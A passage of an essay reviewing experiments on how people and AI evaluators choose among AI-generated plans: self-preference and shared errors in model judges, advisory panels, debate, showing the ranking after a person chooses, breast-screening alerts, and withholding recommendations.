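Language models often rate their own answers more highly than other models do. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. To account for differences in answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer got from the other seven. Every model ranked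 its own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding the authors' names did not prevent this. On 200 of the questions, the average gap was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The models were presumably responding to something in the answers, such as style or reasoning. A model may also apply the same beliefs when it judges as when it writes. If it believes a drug is the right treatment, it will recommend the drug and then approve of the recommendation. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the authors or the other judges were more accurate.

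Using a different model from the same company may not solve the problem. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no model judged its own answers, but support for a family's answers was still 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this removed about 61% of the measured effect. The bias varies a lot, though, and *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

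Self-preference matters most when several generators compete, as they could in Drexler's open agency. If a single generator wrote every plan on the menu, a bias toward its style wouldn't favor any one plan. The evaluator could still rate the whole menu too highly and fail to reject it when every plan is bad. Ansari and colleagues found that models also differ in how generously they score their own answers. On a five-point scale, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, even though it ranked them higher.

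### Shared errors

When one generator writes all the plans, shared mistakes are a bigger problem than self-preference. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

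A majority vote doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel really contains. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

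k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had given it. The sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable readings.

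Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the three-plan example, each judge is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 9% of cases, and a correlation of 0.39 raises this to about 17%. If both pick the same wrong plan in three quarters of those cases, the judges agree about 70% of the time and are right in 82% of their agreements. Their agreement is still useful, but it is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 8% for independent judges.

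The formula also shows why choosing an evaluator from another family may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, partly by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% against 8.4%).

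Suppose the generator and the evaluator each accept 10% of bad plans. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 3.3%. Halving the evaluator's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces the share to 2.9%. An accurate evaluator from the same family may therefore be a better choice than a weaker one from a different family.

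Giving the evaluator different evidence from the generator could help with both accuracy and independence. An evaluator that tests the caches on last month's traffic or reads the advertising contract can notice things the generator couldn't have known, and so could a colleague from the billing team. Even then, an evaluator can't choose a plan that nobody has written. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some open-ended maths and coding problems that none of them solved, so no method of choosing among their answers could have produced a right one.

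### Panels and second opinions

Choosers may get recommendations from several systems at once. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions. People made their own prediction before seeing the advice.

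Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Unanimous advice was hard to resist even when it was wrong. In the income task, some people made the right prediction and then got the wrong answer from a panel of three. They kept their own answer 60% of the time when the panel was split two to one, but only 21% of the time when it was unanimous. The other two tasks showed similar gaps. Cases that fool all three advisers may be misleading in themselves, which could explain some of the difference. People reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

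On two of the tasks, a single dissenter among five advisers made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. A generator and one evaluator can't form a majority with a lone dissenter. They either agree, which may make the chooser less careful, or disagree and leave the chooser with a tie.

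In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin tested how a second opinion affects people's use of an AI's advice. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's answer alone or that answer and another person's opinion. Those who got a second opinion followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right, so their accuracy did not change significantly.

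Poor second opinions may be part of the reason. In one version, the second opinion agreed with the AI only about 30% of the time. Since the AI was right 75% of the time and there were only two possible answers, those opinions could have been right at most about 55% of the time. But the versions where the second opinion agreed more often did not improve accuracy either.

A second experiment, with 516 people, described some of the opinions as coming from another AI. The stated source made no significant difference, and accuracy fell in two of the four versions with second opinions. In a third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once, and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, followed fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers. That result is less certain because it covers only people who chose to ask.

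*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported an experiment that split an AI's advice into parts that could conflict. Again, the way the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Learning that two systems disagree makes people more cautious, but they also need a way to work out which is right.

### One advocate or two

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. Debaters have a reason to point out each other's mistakes, but a consultant can leave out anything that weakens its case.

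For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological topics. Each question had one true and one false answer. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those who talked to a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

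The debate group's improvement looks large partly because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some members would have moved to the right answer just by guessing again. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), compared groups that had more similar starting accuracy. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

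These comparisons don't show that debate is better than an ordinary recommendation. Carro and colleagues told the consultant which answer to defend, and it was the wrong one half the time. A plan generator marks the plan it rates highest, which may be right far more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a closer case in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a model was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This helped when the model was wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall.

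Debate is also less reliable when the judge is an AI. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. An evaluator much weaker than the generator could therefore do worse after reading the generator's arguments.

Discussion among AI judges can also reduce their accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. These scores are low because the researchers had given some judges false beliefs at the start. An organisation that uses several copies of one model as evaluators should probably have them vote separately.

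### Verdicts, criticisms and disagreements

A separate evaluator may produce a better mark, but the mark can still displace the chooser's own judgment. Lu and colleagues found that people responded similarly to second opinions whether they thought a person or an AI had given them, so there is little reason to expect people to resist a mark because a different system placed it.

A better recommendation may be enough for a choice between caches, but not in a design that relies on people to catch what AI systems miss. If the person choosing accepts every recommendation, the evaluator becomes the last check. The evaluator could instead give only criticisms, or the system could show only where the generator and the evaluator disagree.

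*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for holding back the verdict. People checking facts in AI-written text relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

An evaluator that only criticizes would state the strongest objection to each plan. For example, write-through may be too slow when traffic jumps, write-back can lose visits that advertisers pay for, and the version with a log takes an extra day to build. Such criticism could have helped the pilots who accepted the computer's poor route to San Antonio without looking for its faults. A developer can also check a specific criticism more easily than an overall verdict.

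Criticisms can still reveal the evaluator's preference. If it lists five faults in one plan and one in another, most people will guess which it prefers. Requiring the same number for each plan would hide this, but it could make a trivial fault look as important as a fatal one. It would be better for the evaluator to state how bad each problem is and when it would occur, such as "a crash could lose up to 30 seconds of paid visits". If the evaluator thinks a plan is dangerous, it should say so plainly, even though that discourages people from choosing it.

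To show only disagreements, the generator and the evaluator would each record a pick privately, and a program would compare them. If the picks differ, the chooser sees both, with a reason for each, but isn't told which system made which pick. If they match, the chooser sees no mark. In the example with independent errors, the best plan is one of the two picks in about 90% of disagreements. Choosing between them at random would be right 45% of the time, the same as always following either system, so a chooser who knows anything useful about the case should do better.

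The drawback is that the chooser doesn't see the systems' pick when they agree. In that example, the shared pick is right 92% of the time, while the chooser's own judgment may be right only 60% of the time. But a chooser who hasn't seen the pick may notice a mistake that both systems have made. Hiding the shared pick is a bad idea for routine choices when the systems are accurate, but it may be a good idea if they share many errors or a bad plan could do great harm.

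Showing two picks doesn't guarantee that people will think for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's top two answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The same pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. An evaluator could similarly find the fact or preference that decides between the two picks. If the generator picks write-back and the evaluator picks write-through, it may be useful to ask the developer whether advertisers pay for each visit.

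## Revealing the ranking after the person has chosen

In the human-first order, a person records a choice from an unmarked menu and only then sees the system's ranking. This makes the first choice independent, whereas showing people where two systems disagree reveals both systems' preferences before they form a view. The person can still use the ranking to correct a mistake. But people tend to stick with what they have already chosen, so a good ranking may help them less than if they had seen it earlier.

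### The procedure and its records

For the visit counter's cache, the order has four steps:

1. The agent writes the plans and ranks them, and a program stores the ranking out of sight.
2. The developer reads an unmarked menu and records a choice, a short reason for it and a confidence from 1 to 5.
3. The program reveals the stored ranking and the agent's reasons.
4. The developer makes a final choice, which may differ from the first.

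The agent has to store its ranking before it learns what the developer chose, which is safer than telling it to ignore the choice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one version, the doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model had instructions to analyse the case independently first. Those instructions evidently failed. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any doctor's answers.

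Recording the person's first choice makes it possible to count how often they disagreed with the AI. In a study of knee scans described in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only about 3% of cases, although their final answers matched it 71% of the time. In the other matching cases, they had agreed with the AI from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only disagreements as evidence of reliance, because when the first choice and the advice match, nobody can tell which one the person followed.

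In the earlier example with three plans, the chooser and the system disagreed in about 52 of every 100 choices. The system was right in 28 of those, the chooser in 18 and neither in six. An organisation that later finds out which plans worked can compare its own records with figures like these to see whether its choosers switch at the right times.

The written reason records what the developer was thinking before the agent's arguments could influence it. In the coin-flip trial, most analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their decisions, which developers can't do if they write their reasons before seeing those arguments. The written reason also helps the developer judge whether the agent has raised anything new. The radiologists who double-counted the AI's evidence failed to make that judgment. And if the developer mentions that traffic will jump next week, the agent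 can produce a second ranking that takes this into account.

Revealing the ranking can affect a developer's confidence even when it doesn't change their choice. If the developer and the agent both pick write-through, the developer's choice stays the same, but they may feel surer of it. Campagner and colleagues count this added confidence as a good sign if the shared answer is right and a bad one if it is wrong.

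### Attachment to the first choice

Psychologists studied this problem long before people took advice from AI. In 1995, Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley compared people who formed an opinion before hearing from advisers with people who heard the advice first. For numerical estimates, researchers often measure how far the advice moves someone:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

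Suppose a developer expects a job to take 10 days, the agent estimates 20, and the developer settles on 13. The developer has moved 3 days across a 10-day gap, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if the developer ignored the agent and 1 if they adopted its estimate. If the two estimates were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the best weight would be 0.5.

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) used a companion measure, the weight people give to their own estimate, which is 0.7 in this example. They found that people usually gave their own estimates more weight than the advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's.

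A later experiment raises a problem for having the person choose before seeing the ranking. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Participants who knew which food it was could form their own opinion, and they held on to it. Those who did not know had only the other people's estimates, which they weighed evenly, and they were more accurate. This result applies best to tasks where the chooser's opinion is no better than anyone else's, but a developer who knows about next week's traffic has more to lose by suspending judgment.

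The weight of advice can't be measured for plans, because a person can't move 30% of the way from write-back to write-through, so researchers count switches instead. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgment only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong. Attachment to their own answers therefore protected them from bad advice but also kept them from getting most of the benefit of good advice.

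Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, and found large differences between tasks. In all four studies, the clinicians answered before they saw the AI's advice, so the analysis can't show whether that order is better than the reverse. It does show how attached the clinicians were to their first answers. The last column of the table gives the ratio of wrong answers they kept despite correct advice to wrong answers they gave up. A ratio above 1 means they kept more than they gave up.

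| Study | AI's accuracy | Final answers that matched the AI's | Answers changed after the advice | Self-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 71% | 6% | 6.9 |
| Heart traces | 70% | 79% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 72% | 24% | 0.2 |
| Endoscopy videos | 80% | 81% | 8% | 1.9 |

The figures for X-rays come from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so they may not mean much. In the endoscopy study, by far the largest with 274 participants, clinicians kept wrong answers nearly twice as often as they corrected them.

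Confident people are less likely to switch to an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an analysis of 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. At that rate, someone who would switch 60% of the time at a confidence of 2 would switch about 34% of the time at 4. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the difference isn't just due to confident people being right more often.

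Effort may also make people less willing to change their choice. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had spent longer making up their own minds were less likely to let the AI change them. This is a drawback of delaying the ranking, because the delay is meant to make people think harder first. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that people who could revise an answer turned down AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgments.

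### What attachment costs

In the three-plan example, suppose the chooser keeps the first choice in a share s of disagreements, regardless of who is right, and otherwise switches to the system's pick. Always switching would score 70%. Keeping a first choice gains a correct answer in the 18% of cases where only the chooser is right and loses one in the 28% where only the system is. The accuracy is therefore:

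0.70 + 0.18s − 0.28s = 0.70 − 0.10s

Someone who keeps half of their first choices scores 65%, and someone who never switches scores 60%, as if there were no ranking. The cost per kept choice depends only on the gap between the two accuracies:

accuracy = system's accuracy − s × (system's accuracy − chooser's accuracy)

This holds even if their errors are not independent. If the system were right only 50% of the time, sticking with their first answer would raise people's scores. The knee-scan result also looks better under this formula. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%, so ignoring the AI completely would have lowered their score by only about one point compared with always following it. For the heart traces, where clinicians scored 56% and the AI 70%, ignoring the AI would have lowered the score by 14 points.

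People do somewhat better than the formula if they are more likely to keep a choice when it is right. At the rates that Berger and colleagues found, the chooser in the example would score about 66%:

0.42 + 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.34 ≈ 0.66

The 0.42 is the share of cases in which the chooser and the system are both right from the start. To beat the system's 70%, the chooser would have to keep right choices at least 1.56 times (28/18) as often as wrong ones. In those datasets, people kept 80% of their right choices and 66% of their wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.2.

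Revealing the ranking after the person has chosen can still help if seeing it first would make them overlook private information. In the earlier version of the example, a chooser who ignored such information half the time scored 73% instead of 76%. If writing down a choice first makes the chooser use that information every time, the human-first order does better as long as the chooser keeps fewer than about one in five first choices in the other disagreements with the ranking. The ten datasets suggest that many people would keep more than that. They might do better with a rule such as keeping the first choice only if they recorded high confidence and can name a fact the system lacks.

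The case for revealing the ranking afterward is even stronger when plans are occasionally disastrous, because people who choose before seeing the ranking have to read the plans and may notice a dangerous one. In the earlier example with occasional disasters, people who read every plan did less harm on average than people who stopped reading once they saw a mark. Choosing first keeps that benefit only if people don't drop a sound objection to a dangerous plan after learning that the system ranks it first.

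### Experiments that compare the two orders

The clearest evidence for having people choose before they see the AI's recommendation comes from a trial in which the advice was bad in half of the cases. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, recruited 240 trainee teachers in China. Each of the 12 main scenarios offered four teaching plans and four rationales, and an answer counted as right only if both matched an expert panel's. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and emphasised calling on students at random.

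Both groups answered twice, but one saw the recommendation before its first answer and the other saw it between the two answers. When the recommendation was misleading, the group that saw it later had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer and 60% lower odds of copying both parts of the recommendation. When the recommendation was good, that group had about 18% lower odds of being right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so this difference was not statistically significant, but a real loss is still possible.

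Whether choosing first helps on average depends on how often the system's recommendations are bad. Suppose people who see the recommendation first are right 50% of the time when it is bad and 80% when it is good. Based on Yan's odds ratios, people who choose first would be right about 66% and 77% of the time, respectively. Choosing first would then improve average accuracy only if more than about 18% of recommendations were bad. That threshold would be lower if choosing first turned out to reduce accuracy less when the recommendation is good.

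In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was better than the doctors, and the human-first order showed no advantage. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources such as medical websites. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis scored 82%, and those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The comparison may be unfair to the human-first order, because the model tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses. Even so, consulting it second raised doctors' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

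In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested other ways to delay advice. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict immediately or could ask for it, which they did in about 27% of cases. Overall accuracy was about the same. When the AI was right, people were more accurate if they always saw its verdict. When it was wrong, they were most accurate in cases where they hadn't asked. The researchers also tried showing the verdict only after people had made a decision that contradicted it. They conclude that no single way to present advice suits every use.

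The order matters for shopping information too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews had the most influence when people read them before the reviews. When the summary came afterwards, people often didn't revise their opinion.

*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a trial with managers, has finished but has no published results. It ended with 102 people with leadership experience, short of its target of at least 200. The trial doesn't compare answering before seeing the advice with answering after, because everyone who gets advice answers first. Half of the managers got helpful advice on two cases, and the others got none. Both groups then considered a case in which a company had spent $90 million on an AI model and could spend $10 million more to launch it, although it would probably lose money. The advice wrongly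 recommended the launch to protect what the company had already spent. If good advice on the first two cases made managers more willing to accept the bad advice, the protection from choosing first might wear off as people come to trust a system.

### Alerts in German breast screening

German breast screening has used part of the human-first order on a large scale. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. In the PRAIM study, they could use a viewer with AI support. The viewer did not point out suspicious areas while they read. If a radiologist judged the scans normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, an alert appeared and showed where to look. The radiologist then had to review the decision and accept or reject the AI's suggestion.

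Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report the results for 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read in this viewer:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans the AI rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown after a radiologist had judged the scans normal | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
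| Women called back for more tests after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and these diagnoses made up 12% of all cancers in the group. The radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, so they were not accepting them automatically. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were mistakes, because finding out will take years of follow-up.

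After statistical adjustment, screening with the viewer found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The study was not randomised, since radiologists decided case by case whether to use the viewer. The viewer also had a second AI feature besides the alert, an ordinary mark that tagged 59% of the scans in this group as normal before anyone had read them. We therefore can't tell from the overall improvement how well the human-first part works alone. The 204 cancers are better evidence, because they followed alerts that appeared after a radiologist had missed something.

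This version takes little time because most readings end without an alert. Scans that the AI rated highly suspicious took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor a warning. Even if each alert had added two minutes, the average increase would have been about one second per woman screened. A coding agent could similarly object only after the developer has picked a cache that would lose paid visits.

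The AI can also give its input even later. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), it served as an extra reader after the usual two and flagged scans for another review.

### Sending disagreements to a second person

Berger and colleagues propose leaving out the final step, in which people compare the AI's answer with their own. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice and breaks the tie, so nobody has to decide how much to trust the AI.

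The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from the ten datasets, pairing people who had judged the same cases without help. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.45 points. The second person, acting as tie-breaker, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people gave up their own wrong answer for the AI's. But the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own correct answer. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

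For a choice between two options, if both people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the accuracy is:

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With h = 0.6 and a = 0.7, the result is about 70%, which is better than the 66% for people who see the advice and cling to their first choice, but no better than the AI alone. The procedure needs competent people. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, some forms of AI advice with explanations worked better.

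The main drawback is the time the second person spends. Disagreements arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest having less experienced staff make the first judgment and using experts only to break ties. A senior engineer could settle whether write-back is safe for the visit counter, but not whether the developer would rather ship fast or build something robust, because that depends on what the developer wants. It is also less clear who is responsible for the choice if the tie-breaker overrules the developer.

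### Comments on a plan the user wrote

The system can also comment on the person's reasoning without recommending an option. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for building an investment portfolio from 31 funds. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI first asked people to write down their planned trades and their reasons, then added comments to their text in bold, for example about risks or overlaps between funds. The researchers told ExtendAI not to recommend specific funds, but it occasionally named some as alternatives.

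In the experiment, 21 people, most of whom had experience with such funds, used each assistant once to revise a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined | 20 | 13 |
| Trades that reflected the AI's influence | 23% | 45% |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 67% | 86% |
| Were satisfied once they saw the results | 67% | 43% |
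| Said the assistant gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |

The influence figure for ExtendAI counts trades that were not in the person's original plan, while the figure for RecommendAI counts trades the assistant had suggested. Reicherts and colleagues did not run significance tests because the study had so few people, and the portfolios' results came from made-up prices. Still, the pattern is plausible. Writing a plan first took about eight minutes and kept people closer to their own ideas, while recommendations gave them more new ones. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

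A plan generator could use this method for step 3. After the developer picks write-back and explains why, the agent could comment that a crash would lose visits that advertisers pay for, but keep its ranking hidden. The developer would still learn the missing fact, without having to defend their choice against another. But comments on one plan may not lead the developer to a better one.

### Time, fatigue and careless first choices

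Choosing first takes longer, though the amount varies. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI, compared with 631 seconds when it went first. That difference was not significant, but it widened to 92 seconds and became significant once the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or so is reasonable for a diagnosis. For a developer who answers 40 small questions a day, it would add up to at least 40 minutes, and the developer may tire and start typing the same empty reason every time.

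In an emergency, people may move on before a delayed ranking appears. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on urgent medical decisions in which the recommendation appeared after a delay. In 103 of 306 cases with a correct recommendation, people had answered and moved on before it appeared. The delay also kept some people from seeing wrong recommendations, but a designer who wants everyone to see the ranking must prevent them from finalizing their choice until they have seen it.

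People may also put less effort into a first choice if they know that a ranking is coming. Combined with attachment, this could make the procedure worse than having no ranking at all. Suppose the chooser's accuracy falls from 60% to 50% through carelessness, and they then keep 70% of their first choices when the system disagrees. With a system that is right 70% of the time, they end up at 56%:

0.70 − 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.56

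One remedy is to make the first choice final in a random tenth of cases, without warning. The developer then has a reason to take every first choice seriously, and the organisation gets a regular measure of how well people choose unaided. If people would choose correctly 70% of the time with the ranking and 60% without it, this lowers overall accuracy by about one percentage point. It would be a bad idea where a single mistake could do great harm.

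Some plans are too long or technical to compare properly without help. A person faced with four 80-page plans for a factory may pick one from the summaries and then feel committed to a choice that involved little judgment. In such cases, it may be better for the person to write down requirements before seeing the ranking than to choose a plan. They could write that the factory must open by June, that it can't depend on a single supplier and that another £2 million would be acceptable for a safer site. Once the ranking appears, they can check the top plan against that list. This records what the person wanted before the system's preference could change it, though it doesn't provide an independent comparison of the plans.

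## Marking some choices and not others

A coding agent that asks 40 questions a day can mark a plan when it has good reason to prefer one and leave the other menus unmarked. This takes none of the developer's time, unlike having them choose before they see the agent's preference. But the designer has to decide when the agent should leave a menu unmarked, and developers may draw conclusions from the missing label.

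### Fear of overruling advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) makes a theoretical case for withholding recommendations. In its model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one of them. The person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. The person interprets the recommendation correctly, but feels an extra loss if they go against it and turn out to be wrong.

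Suppose write-through is the safe choice for the visit counter and write-back the risky one. If the server doesn't crash, write-through has slowed the service unnecessarily, which carries a penalty of 1. If it crashes, write-back loses paid visits, which carries a penalty of 3. A developer who overrules the agent and is wrong also has to explain this to a manager, which feels like a further penalty of 1.

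| Choice and outcome | Actual cost | Felt cost if advised to take the risk | Felt cost if advised to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no crash | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Safe, crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, no crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, crash | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Let p be the chance of a crash, as the developer sees it after taking the advice into account. The risky choice costs 3p on average and the safe one costs 1 − p, so the developer should take the risk as long as p is no more than 25%. In general, if needless caution costs c₁, a bad risk costs c₂, and the extra losses for those two mistakes are d₁ and d₂, the highest chance of a bad outcome that the person will accept is:

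with no extra loss: c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) = 1/4 = 25%

advised to take the risk: (c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁) = 2/5 = 40%

advised to play safe: c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂) = 1/5 = 20%

A developer who puts the chance of a crash at 35% should therefore choose the safe option, but will choose write-back if the agent recommends it. This raises the average loss from 0.65 to 1.05. The 35% estimate already includes anything the developer learned about the risk from the recommendation, so the higher threshold only distorts the choice.

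The extra loss could come from audits, lawsuits or blame, which may also explain the Kentucky bail decisions. It could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, if people treat the recommended action as their starting point. For someone who feels losses twice as strongly, the extra losses equal the ordinary losses of 1 and 3. The 40% threshold then stays the same, and the 20% threshold falls to about 14%.

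McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the person and the designer agree about the ordinary costs. If the two disagree, the distortion can be useful. A developer who cares too little about lost visits may make better choices for the company if overruling cautious advice feels uncomfortable.

### What a "don't know" answer adds

Now suppose the algorithm can also output "don't know". The person then learns that the case is close, which they couldn't learn when the algorithm had to recommend an action. They also have no advice to go against, so they return to the 25% threshold and can act freely on private information. For example, a developer who knows that a more reliable server arrives tomorrow can choose write-back without worrying about how it will look.

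McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a simple case. The person and the algorithm each see a different number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm can't pass on its number, only a recommendation. With the costs from the cache example, and with the algorithm choosing the best cutoffs for its recommendations, the average cost per choice is:

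| | No extra loss | Extra loss of 1 | Extra loss too large for anyone to overrule the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Risky" or "safe" | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.375 |
| "Risky", "safe" or "don't know" | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.188 |

A person with no extra loss gains 0.063 from the "don't know" option, purely because it conveys more information. With an extra loss of 1, the gain is 0.069, about a tenth larger, so freeing people to overrule the system adds little at this level. When nobody dares to overrule the system, the gain is 0.188, about three times the gain with no extra loss, and advice without a "don't know" option is no better than no advice.

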